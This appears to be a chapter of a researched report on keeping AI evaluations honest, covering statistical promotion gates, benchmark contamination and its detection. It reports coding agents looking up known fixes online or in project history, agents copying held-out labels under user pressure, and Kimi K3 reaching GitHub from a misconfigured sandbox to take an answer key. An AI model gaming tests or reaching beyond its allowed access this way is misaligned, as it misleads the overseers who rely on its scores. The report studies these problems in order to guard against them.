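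An automatic improvement loop often needs its test set only to decide whether to promote the latest candidate. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) makes that decision with a betting game. The current version and the candidate attempt the same items, and the game ignores every item that both pass or both fail. The game starts with one unit of money and bets half of its holdings on the candidate at each remaining item. The holdings grow by half if the candidate passed and shrink by half if the current version did. PACE promotes the candidate as soon as the holdings reach 20 units, and rejects it if the items run out first.

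If the candidate is no better, the bets are at best fair. A player in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one unit into 20, which limits the risk of a false promotion to 5%. The limit holds no matter how often PACE checks the total, so PACE can stop early and run fewer evaluations.

The contract-review agent that rose from 80 to 84 passes did so by passing six contracts it had previously failed and failing two it had previously passed. PACE would reject it, because its holdings would end at 2.8 units and could never exceed 11.4, whatever order the results came in. Eight new passes with no new failures would be enough for PACE to accept it.

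ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, while another model edited their instructions. The loop reused 40 grade-school mathematics problems to decide which edits to keep, and a separate set of 120 problems measured the real effect. When no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied randomly, a loop that kept every higher-scoring edit accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no measured gain. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the larger ones lost less or nothing. PACE accepted less than one edit per run, but so did a simpler paired test with a fixed number of items, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring significant evidence before keeping an edit, whichever of the two tests is used.

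PACE has two weaknesses as a safeguard for long runs. The 5% risk applies to each candidate, so 100 useless candidates could produce an average of five false promotions. The proof also assumes each candidate is independent of the test items, and ZayxShawn leaves the effect of reusing those items in a loop as an empirical question.

### REUSE: an error budget for the whole run

REUSE, the method of Sun and colleagues, addresses both gaps as well as selection within a round. It promises that, with 95% probability, every promotion in the entire run is a real improvement. The proof needs two assumptions:

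- The test set is a random sample from the target tasks, independent of the development data, the starting system and the optimiser's random choices.
- The test set affects the search only through the promotion decisions. The optimiser sees no scores and no results for individual items.

REUSE compares a candidate with the current version using a paired sign test, which counts only the items on which exactly one of the two succeeds. If the candidate is no better, its chance of winning each of these items should be at most one half, the chance of heads in a fair coin toss. For the contract agent, the chance of at least six heads in eight tosses is 14.5%, which is far too high to justify promoting the candidate.

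How small the chance must be depends on how many decision histories were possible. Suppose each round has *K* candidates and REUSE has made *p* promotions before round *t*. The earlier promotions could have fallen in any *p* of the *t* − 1 rounds, and each could have gone to any of *K* candidates. Every such history leads to its own current system and its own next *K* candidates, and REUSE reserves part of the error budget for all of them. With α as the risk for the whole run, each comparison receives

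$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

The factors *t*(*t* + 1) and (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) keep the total within α no matter how long the run lasts. Half of each share goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

With α = 5% and one candidate per round, the first candidate must pass at the 0.6% level, which takes eight fixes without a breakage. In the fourth round, after two promotions, it takes 15 fixes without a breakage. Sun and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of threshold rules, the threshold has to become stricter at roughly this rate. They imagine an attacker who attaches an irrelevant tweak to each small but real improvement. Each promotion then indicates that the tweak happened to do well on the test items. The attacker finally submits a candidate whose only change is a combination of the lucky tweaks, much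 as the leaderboard attack combined lucky lists. If the threshold is too lenient, the gate promotes this candidate.

### The comparison on forest-cover data

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with other promotion rules in their forest-cover experiment. They ran every rule 30 times with 2,000 test items and 30 times with 10,000. The "PACE-style" rule was a simple paired test at the 5% level, without the betting. The "Bonferroni-style" rule corrected for the 1,600 possible comparisons in a run. The promotion counts below are totals over 30 runs, and the gains are average true improvements in percentage points.

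| Promotion rule | False / all promotions, 2,000 items | True gain | False / all promotions, 10,000 items | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 75 / 390 | 7.04 | 71 / 426 | 7.19 |
| PACE-style | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 3 / 243 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni-style | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0 / 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0 / 177 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 items, REUSE made no false promotions and gained three times as much as the Bonferroni-style rule. It gained more because better candidates reached the test, not because the test was more lenient. The Bonferroni-style rule required significance at the 0.003% level, and REUSE's threshold is about as strict by the fourth test. REUSE first screened changes on 20,000 development items and, in ten further runs with the same settings, used the test set only about four times per run. The other rules tested up to eight candidates on the test set in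 every round, and their optimisers also saw the test scores. REUSE's average promotion brought about 2.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for the highest-score rule.

The comparison therefore combines the effects of the statistical gate and a large development set. When Sun and colleagues had REUSE test one candidate in every round, it still made no false promotions, but with 2,000 items it made only one promotion per run.

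To test what the gate adds, they also weakened the development screen to 500 items so that more bad candidates got through. Over ten runs with 10,000 test items, the gate rejected all nine submitted candidates that were not improvements. Ten runs without the gate produced six false promotions, the worst of which was a loss of 0.56 points. The final true improvement was about the same with or without the gate.

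In the main experiment, too, the highest-score rule made 75 mistakes but ended as high as REUSE. A team that only wants a good final classifier would have gained little from REUSE. It is more useful when a single harmful promotion would do serious damage, or when a team needs evidence of progress and has no fresh items. With 2,000 reused items, REUSE could certify an average total gain of at least 3.1 points, when the true gain was 7.0.

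### What the restrictions cost

Strict gates miss small improvements. For REUSE, the smallest gain that the sign test can reliably detect is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

where *d* is the share of items on which the two versions get different results. If they differ on 10% of 2,000 items, the threshold in the fourth round after two promotions is about 3 points. With 300 items it would be 7 or 8. If REUSE instead tested eight unscreened candidates in every round, the threshold after 200 rounds and three promotions would be about 6 points even with 2,000 items. PACE also gave up some real progress. When ZayxShawn planted a flaw whose removal was worth 18 points, the loop with PACE gained 14 on average and the loop without it gained all 18, though 17% of the latter's promotions were harmful.

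A team can partly get around this by testing several small changes as a bundle, as REUSE's development screen in effect allowed. But a successful bundle may contain a harmful change.

Engineers also lose details that help them fix problems. In the contract example, an engineer found the problem with renewal terms by reading the failed reviews, and couldn't have found it from the word "rejected" alone. The team would still need a separate development set to diagnose failures, and every contract it puts there is one fewer for the gate. Bertran and colleagues' agents did well with one bit of feedback per submission, but they had plenty of training data to study.

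The guarantees also require that the test set was independent at the start. If engineers have already tuned the agent on the 100 sealed contracts, adding REUSE cannot undo that. Bertran and colleagues note that a language model may also have memorized test items during its original training, which limits on feedback cannot prevent. They argue that their agents' gradual progress makes this unlikely in their experiments, but they could not rule it out.

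Even a fully independent test set supports conclusions only about the kind of cases it contains, as scored by its judge. If the company starts receiving leases and all its test contracts are supply agreements, REUSE could correctly certify a change that makes the agent worse at handling leases.

It is also unclear how well the approach would work for language-model agents. In the REUSE experiment, a language model proposed the changes, but the system being tested was a conventional classifier for tabular terrain data, with tens of thousands of labelled examples. Teams that test agents on long tasks may have only a few hundred cases, which are slow and expensive to run. ZayxShawn did test language models, but used small ones and changed only their instructions.

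## Test items in training data

A team that limits feedback from its test set can still get inflated scores if the language model's original training data included the test items. Developers train these models on a large part of the public web, which includes most well-known benchmarks, often with their answers.

### How test items get in

A web crawler can collect the same test item many times, because people copy benchmark files into code repositories, papers and forum threads. Coding benchmarks have a further problem because their tasks often come from public repositories. In SWE-bench, a widely used test of software engineering, a model has to fix real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out that many developers train models on the same repositories, which also contain the human-written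 fix for each bug.

A developer may delete every exact copy of a test item and still leave paraphrases and translations in the data. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) cites earlier research in which such rewrites escaped text-matching filters and still allowed models to overfit a benchmark. Generating synthetic data can produce such rewrites by accident. If someone asks a language model for a thousand practice problems and pastes in test items as examples, some of the output may be the same items with different names.

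Test items can also enter training data through the logs of companies that host models. In October 2026 a pseudonymous user suggested that the Chinese company MiniMax had trained on such logs, according to TecnoAndroid's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash sotto accusa*. In June the testing firm Artificial Analysis had run its AA-Omniscience benchmark, which has about 6,000 questions, only 600 of them public, on MiniMax's M3. At the time, M3 was available only through MiniMax's own servers. Its successor later did surprisingly well on the benchmark. The user altered one question so that its answer changed, and reported that only the new MiniMax model still gave the old answer. This suggests memorization, but the question was one of the 600 public ones, so the result is not evidence that MiniMax took the private ones from its logs, and the accusation remains unproven.

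A team can also contaminate its own test. Suppose the contract-review company wants to fine-tune its model (train it further) on its whole archive of past reviews. The 100 sealed contracts came from that archive, so the company has to remove them before training, along with any renewals that repeat the same text with new dates.

### Copies, rewrites and practice

For the contract agent, an exact copy would be a sealed contract together with the lawyer's answer. A same-meaning copy might be that contract translated into German or with the company names changed. Other supply agreements with renewal terms hidden in an annex are practice on the same kind of task, not copies. Training data is meant to provide such practice, and a higher score afterward may reflect a real skill.

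*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "benchleaking" from "benchmaxxing". Benchleaking means that a benchmark's own test examples enter the training data. Benchmaxxing means that a developer optimises for a benchmark without using its test examples, for instance by writing similar problems, tuning the model to the answer format or guessing what the grader rewards. Benchmaxxing can also make a score misleading if the model becomes good at one narrow style of problem, but deleting test items from the training data would not fix this.

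It is hard to say whether a synthetic problem counts as a copy of a test item when it keeps the item's structure but changes its numbers. One way to decide is to treat the problem as a copy if training on it helps with one particular test item much more than with others of the same kind.

### One hundred copies of a mathematics test

Finding a test item in the training data does not show how much that item raised the model's score, because the model might have solved it anyway. To measure the effect, researchers have to add test items to the training data on purpose.

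Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained language models of five sizes from scratch, from 34 million to 344 million parameters. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set to the training text. The test set has 5,000 competition math problems, and models must write out a solution instead of choosing from a list.

Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test problems solved almost none of them, about the same as uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the models had not learned mathematics by rewording the problems without changing the numbers and, separately, changing the numbers without rewording the problems. In both cases, scores fell back to almost zero, regardless of model size or the number of copies.

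One hundred copies of the test set made up about a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest model's, because the test set contains about 1.4 million tokens and each model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter. The same 100 copies would be a negligible share of the trillions of tokens used to train a frontier model. But larger models memorize more easily, and in this experiment they also gained more from the same number of copies. The threshold of 100 may therefore be quite different at larger scales.

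Much smaller doses changed the probabilities that the models assigned to the reference solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this with the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln *p* over all tokens in the solutions, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. They fitted a curve to estimate how low the loss could go with unlimited computing power. The estimated floor was 3.59 for clean training data, or a typical probability of 2.7% per token, and 0.035 with 316 copies, or about 97% per token. Nearly all the models trained on even one copy had a loss below the floor for clean data. That floor is extrapolated from five small models and may be wrong, but one copy clearly affected the probabilities without raising the score.

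### When later choices weaken the effect

Training on more fresh text diluted the contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models for up to 16 times as long on new text, without adding more copies of the test. The loss on the test solutions fell for clean models but rose for heavily contaminated ones, because the copies made up a smaller share of their training data. Extra text began to raise the loss at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at one copy for the 93-million-parameter model.

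Legitimate fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems lowered test loss for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test problems, but raised it for models that had seen more. The contaminated models still learned from this training, since their loss on altered problems fell in 14 of 17 conditions, but they also forgot some memorized solutions. A drop in test score after fine-tuning may therefore be a sign of earlier contamination.

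The effect of contamination on scores also depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, and higher temperatures add randomness. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A single wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorized solution. If each token has a 99% chance of matching the memorized text, the model reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time.

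In practice the chance changes along the way, because each correct token makes the next one easier to recall. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at the *t*-th token of a solution is usually close to

$$\mathcal{L}_t \approx E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

where *E*, *A* and α depend on the size of the model and the number of copies. The probability of reciting a whole solution is *e* raised to minus the sum of these losses. If *E* is above zero, the sum keeps growing with length and the probability shrinks exponentially. If *E* is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the sum levels off, so the model can recite even very long solutions. Heavy contamination produces this second pattern, and a higher temperature can undo it.

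### Tasks whose answers nobody could work out

Singh ran a different kind of experiment on two larger, existing models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. The tasks were new, and each required a fact that no model could deduce. A task might describe a short program that keeps all records above a threshold, then give a meaningless code name and four possible thresholds. A private register determined which threshold belonged to that code name. A model without access to the register could only guess, with a 25% chance of being right.

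For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. Singh trained one on the register entries for half of the 1,024 tasks and the other on the entries for the rest. Each entry appeared 32 times in each of two formats. Singh could then compare, on every task, an adapter trained on the answer with one that was not, which rules out the explanation that the leaked tasks were easier.

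| Model and language | Score without exposure | Score with exposure | Gain in points | Gain when reworded | Gain when restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.0% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

All of these gains were statistically significant, though they are modest for answers that the adapters had seen 64 times. If a model either recalls an answer or guesses, a gain of 10.7 points means it recalled about 14% of the answers, and a gain of 3.2 points means about 4%. The size of the gains also depends on Singh's choices to set the temperature to 1.8 in one of the four cases and to multiply the adapters' effect by 0.28 to 0.44. The experiment is better evidence that exposure raises scores than of how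 much it would raise them on an ordinary benchmark.

Rewording Singh's tasks made almost no difference, whereas rewording the MATH problems eliminated the gains. This is probably because Singh's tasks required models to remember one link between a code name and a value, which was the same in every version, while the small models in the MATH experiment had to recite a whole solution. They seem to have needed the exact wording of the problem to start. Real benchmarks contain both kinds of item, so a team can't assume that a paraphrased test is safe.

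### Searching the training data

A developer who has the training data can search it for text from the test, such as any run of a dozen words that appears in both. This is the most direct check, but outsiders can rarely do it because most developers do not release their data. The search misses paraphrases and translations. It can also raise false alarms, for example when the training data contains a newspaper article that a reading test quotes, but not the test's questions or answers.

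A canary string makes test items easier to find in training data. Benchmark creators put this unique marker, usually a long random code, in every file, and developers can then discard any document that contains it. If a finished model can complete the code from its first few characters, it was probably trained on something that contained it. OpenAI recommends strictly filtering for canary strings and password-protecting test files posted online.

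The method depends on everyone who copies the test also copying the marker. Someone who pastes three questions into a forum will usually leave it out, and people who paraphrase or translate the questions have no reason to include it. Developers can also choose not to filter out text that contains the marker. A model that can complete the marker may have learned it from a web page about the benchmark, without being trained on any test items.

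### Testing the model's probabilities

Without the training data, a tester can look for traces in the model itself. Likelihood tests rely on the fact that models usually give higher probabilities to text they trained on. One such method that Singh cites, Min-K% Prob, looks only at the tokens that the model found most surprising. For a text *x*, it takes the set *S* of the least probable tokens, such as the lowest 20%, and averages their log-probabilities:

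$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

New text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns low probability. If even the least likely words have high probabilities, the model may have been trained on the text. But the text may also just be predictable, like a standard contract clause, and Qin and colleagues warn that a low loss does not necessarily mean memorization. The tester therefore needs comparable text that the model was definitely not trained on. Users of many commercial models cannot access the necessary probabilities, and Singh notes that training after pretraining can hide the signal.

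Another test uses the order of the items. The order of questions in a benchmark file is often arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should be no more likely to give the highest probability to that order than to any other. The tester calculates the probability the model gives to the whole file in its published order and in 99 random orders. If the model has not seen the file, the published order has only a 1% chance of getting the highest probability. The test therefore has an exact false-alarm rate, which ordinary likelihood tests lack.

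The order test will usually miss a model that trained on the items in shuffled order, on only a handful of them, or on paraphrases. It can also wrongly flag a model that never trained on the items if the benchmark groups its questions by topic or difficulty, because such a model may still assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled orders. The test's exact false-alarm rate then no longer holds.

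### Fresh twins and altered tasks

A team can also write new items to the same specification and compare the scores. If a model does much worse on the new items, part of its original score probably came from familiarity with the old ones. Unlike the other methods, this one measures the effect on the score and works on any model that answers questions. But the new items may be harder, as the new ImageNet images apparently were. Testing many models helps distinguish the two causes, because harder items should lower every model's score, while contamination should affect some models more than others.

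MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, consists of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, with altered requirements or starting code. A changed requirement may be as simple as using lowercase filenames. The reference solutions and tests change to match. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison, the score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

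These drops suggest that the models may have adapted too closely to the original tasks, but an unusual requirement can also make a task harder for any model, and the two models lost similar amounts. Qin and colleagues did not include a model known to be unfamiliar with DeepSWE, which would have shown how much of the drop came from added difficulty. The result also doesn't show whether the models had trained on leaked tasks or trained heavily on similar ones.

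### Recalled fixes in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks and removed the faulty ones. It became a standard measure for new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same, for two reasons. OpenAI had directly prompted models to recall tasks and found that they had trained on some of them, and it had also found that many tests rejected correct answers.

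OpenAI looked for the first fault by having GPT-5 question three other models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and original fix, and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details that model hadn't been given. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given the details away in its questions, and people then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

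GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code change for one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its fix, including the line numbers, from only the task's identification number. These results show that each model had been trained on at least some of the material. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model remembered, so the results don't show how much memorization raised the scores. Failing to draw out such details also wouldn't prove that a model hadn't been trained on the tasks, since a different set of 15 questions might have worked.

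The second fault concerns the tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks, more than a quarter of the benchmark, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution need not have. One test imported a function by a name that the task never mentioned, so solutions that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the task had not asked for. One description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.
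- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because an earlier model, o3, had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. They were more likely than the rest to have faulty tests, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. A model that failed these and solved every other task would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so flawed tests may explain much of the slowdown.

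Flawed tests lower the score of a model that solves tasks on its own, while contamination raises the score of a model that remembers the answers. A model that remembers the original fix can also pass a test that rejects other correct fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, which involved the Django software, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared around Django 4.1.

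That knowledge may have come from Django's public release notes, which any experienced Django programmer might also have read. It would not count as an exact copy of a test item, and deleting SWE-bench files from the training data would not have removed it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its public tasks come from code under strict copyleft licences, which Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes as a legal barrier to training on that code. The benchmark also has a private part. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of recall, and no model reproduced a complete fix. However, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* found that agents often look up the fixes during the test.

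### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Grading rules can leak into training data, just as questions and answers can. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported such a case in Kimi K3.1 Pro. They used Terminal-Bench, which gives agents command-line tasks and grades the results with tests the agents can't see. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated rules from these hidden tests as if they had been in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

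Qin and colleagues repeated the test on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. During normal work, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks and K3 on 1. They also wrote the beginning of each model's reasoning to get it to list the instructions it had received. K3.1 Pro then listed apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6.

Another model decided what counted as a hidden rule, and some of these rules may have been good guesses. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and K3.1 Pro listed the same four vocal ranges as the hidden test. Music textbooks give standard ranges for these voices, so this example alone is weak evidence. Guessing less easily explains the difference between the two models or the behavior on the edited task, where the instructions contradicted the rule.

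The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with some architectural changes and large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The model probably learned the hidden rules at this stage, but the evidence doesn't show how. The test files may have been in the training data. The model could also have learned the rules from the rewards alone, without receiving the tests as text, if the training tasks included Terminal-Bench tasks or close copies.

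### A base model that continued through the test

Qin and colleagues also tested four base models, which have finished pretraining but have not yet learned to act as assistants. A base model continues whatever text it receives. Testers usually show it several solved examples followed by a question and stop it once it has answered, but Qin and colleagues let it continue. Some models then wrote the next questions in the test set, in order and with the correct answers, although the input contained neither those questions nor their answers.

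A test item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. Only capitalisation, spacing and the order of the options could differ. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own reference code, not just write code that worked.

By this measure, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, while the base models from DeepSeek and Tencent reproduced 9.1% and 6.7%. Both ERNIE and MiMo copied a misspelling, "examble", from one of the HumanEval problems.

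Such matches are much stronger evidence than a low loss, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long question, its answer and its misspelling by chance. Items that resemble one another are an exception. WinoGrande, a common-sense test, consists of paired sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can write the other. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of its items, but Qin and colleagues do not treat this as leakage.

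They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. They call the result the Anti-Hack score.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

When scores are adjusted for leaked items, ERNIE drops from first place to last. But the adjustment assumes that the model would have failed every leaked item without having seen it, which is far too harsh for easy problems. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score fell from 100% to 3.7%. Only six problems had not leaked, and ERNIE solved all six, so 3.7% was the highest adjusted score it could have received.

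GSM8K shows how wide the uncertainty is. Let *L* be the share of leaked items, *a* the accuracy on them and *b* the accuracy on the others. The original score is *La* + (1 − *L*)*b*, and the adjusted score is (1 − *L*)*b*. ERNIE's original score was 91.2% and its adjusted score was 17.2%. With *L* = 80.1%, it solved about 92% of the leaked items and 86% of the others. If it could have solved 86% of the leaked items without having seen them, its clean score would be 86%, much closer to the original score than to the adjusted one.

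Even 86% may be too high, because ERNIE could have memorized some of the other problems without reproducing them exactly. For the same reason, the adjusted score is not a strict lower limit. If two models learned equally from the test items, the adjustment also lowers the score more for the one that recites more of them. ERNIE's true rank among the four models is therefore unclear.

The search can easily miss a leak. HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with more tests and revised reference code. ERNIE had clearly memorized most of these problems, but it reproduced only 6.1% of HumanEval+ under the strict rule. The search would also miss paraphrases, and it might miss a leak if the model trained on shuffled items, because the model might not continue from one item to the next.

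Qin and colleagues found no matches for MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems, in any of the four models, but they caution that this does not prove the training data is clean. Even after training on one to ten copies of all 5,000 MATH test problems, the deliberately contaminated models solved almost none of them, so a search that depends on recited answers would probably have found no matches in those models either.

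## Agents that find the answers during the test

A model that never trained on a test can still get an inflated score if it runs as an agent and can find the answers while it works. Suppose the contract-review company connects its agent to the company's document archive, because earlier agreements help with new ones. The archive also holds the lawyers' reviews of the 100 sealed contracts. When the agent searches for the supplier's name, it finds the lawyer's verdict on the contract it is reviewing. Its answer will be right, but the result doesn't show how well it would handle a contract that no lawyer has reviewed.

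Answers to coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench are especially easy to find because the bugs already have published fixes. Each task starts from the code as it was before the fix, but the agent's copy of the project may include a record of later changes, including the fix. An agent with web access may also find the fix online, or a copy of the benchmark with its hidden tests. Developers may leave answer files or old results in the folder where the agent works.

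### Looked-up fixes in SWE-bench Pro

Cursor, a company that sells AI coding agents, measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. Cursor gave an auditing agent the task descriptions and complete records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor judged whether the model had retrieved the known fix or worked out its own, without knowing which runs had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as retrieval. The model found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of all runs, and took it from the project's history in 9%.

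Some searches began because the model noticed that a bug was old. One task, from the related benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, concerned a 2019 bug in a program called jq, but the test environment contained a newer copy without the bug. When the agent could not reproduce the bug, it inferred that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

Jain then removed the project history and blocked internet access except to sites that distribute standard software components. Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

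Opus 4.8's drop is much smaller than the 63% might suggest. It had retrieved the fix on about 400 tasks, but without retrieval it passed only about 100 fewer, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks anyway. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark, reports a similar proportion. One leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them.

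Cursor has a commercial interest in these findings, because Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and Cursor has one, CursorBench. But the findings also reflect badly on Cursor, whose model Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last among 18 models and settings on SWE-bench Multilingual. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor, although the drops in score don't depend on its judgements.

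### How much the project history contributes

Because Jain closed off the web and the whole project history together, some of the drop may come from losing documentation and older code changes that any programmer might consult. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran a narrower comparison at Amazon's AWS. They kept the internet off throughout and removed only the changes made after each task's starting point. These are some of their results on SWE-bench Pro:

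| Model | Score with later history | Score without it | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.9 |

Scores for ten of the 13 closed models compared changed by about a point or less. The effect depended heavily on the prompt. Qwen3.6 27B scored 49.7% without later history, 51.4% with it under ordinary instructions, and 66.8% when the prompt required the model to consult that history before every edit.

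Claude Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points in the AWS tests but less than one point in Cursor's, even though Cursor closed off more sources. Differences in prompts and harnesses may explain the gap. Jain notes, for example, that models tried to find the answers more often when told to keep working without stopping. A team therefore can't subtract someone else's estimate of the leak from its own score.

It is unclear whether the problem grows with each new model, as Jain's results suggest. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, a later model than Opus 4.8, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs.

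In a task-by-task comparison for SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another revision of the benchmark, Dan and colleagues report that blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Chance is very unlikely to produce such an uneven split, so the leaks had almost certainly raised the score. If the comparison covered all 731 public tasks, the model's score fell by about 23 percentage points.

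### Answers left in the working folder

Agents sometimes find answers that developers gave them for another purpose. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) adapted 34 machine-learning tasks, mostly from Kaggle competitions. In each task, an agent wrote a program that learned from training data and made predictions on a "public" evaluation set. The agent's folder also contained the correct labels for that set. For up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one. The agent never had access to a private evaluation set.

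Chen and colleagues ran 13 agents three times on each task, for 1,326 runs. A judge model marked a run as exploitative if the agent had used the public labels as a shortcut in any round, usually by copying them into its predictions or training on them. It marked 403 runs (30%), including at least one on every task. (The paper's conclusion gives the number as 462.) In a check against human reviewers on 214 rounds, the judge missed 15 cases and raised two false alarms, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

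On a task of locating characters in historical Japanese texts, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the public labels and scored a perfect 1.00 on the public set, but its score of 0.00 on the private set exposed the shortcut. Agents that did better on the private sets also tended to exploit the public labels more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds.

Chen and colleagues also varied the user's tone, using three tasks and four agents, with one run for each combination. On average, the first exploitation came in round 20 with polite requests, round 4 with insistent demands and exclamation marks, and round 12 with abusive messages. Harsher pressure therefore did not always lead to earlier exploitation, though 12 runs per tone are too few to establish the pattern.

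A clear rule had a larger effect. When the prompt banned using the public labels for training, tuning or prediction, exploitative runs fell from 12 out of 12 to one. With a milder reminder that the labels belonged to a held-out test, nine of the 12 runs were still exploitative. The standard prompt contained no such ban, so some of the 403 runs may reflect unclear instructions more than a willingness to break rules. Because one run still broke the ban, keeping the labels out of the agent's folder is a more reliable way to prevent copying.

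### Kimi K3 and BrowseComp

In August 2026 the security company Frontier Security reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had obtained the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. The model found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's answer key and read the solution.

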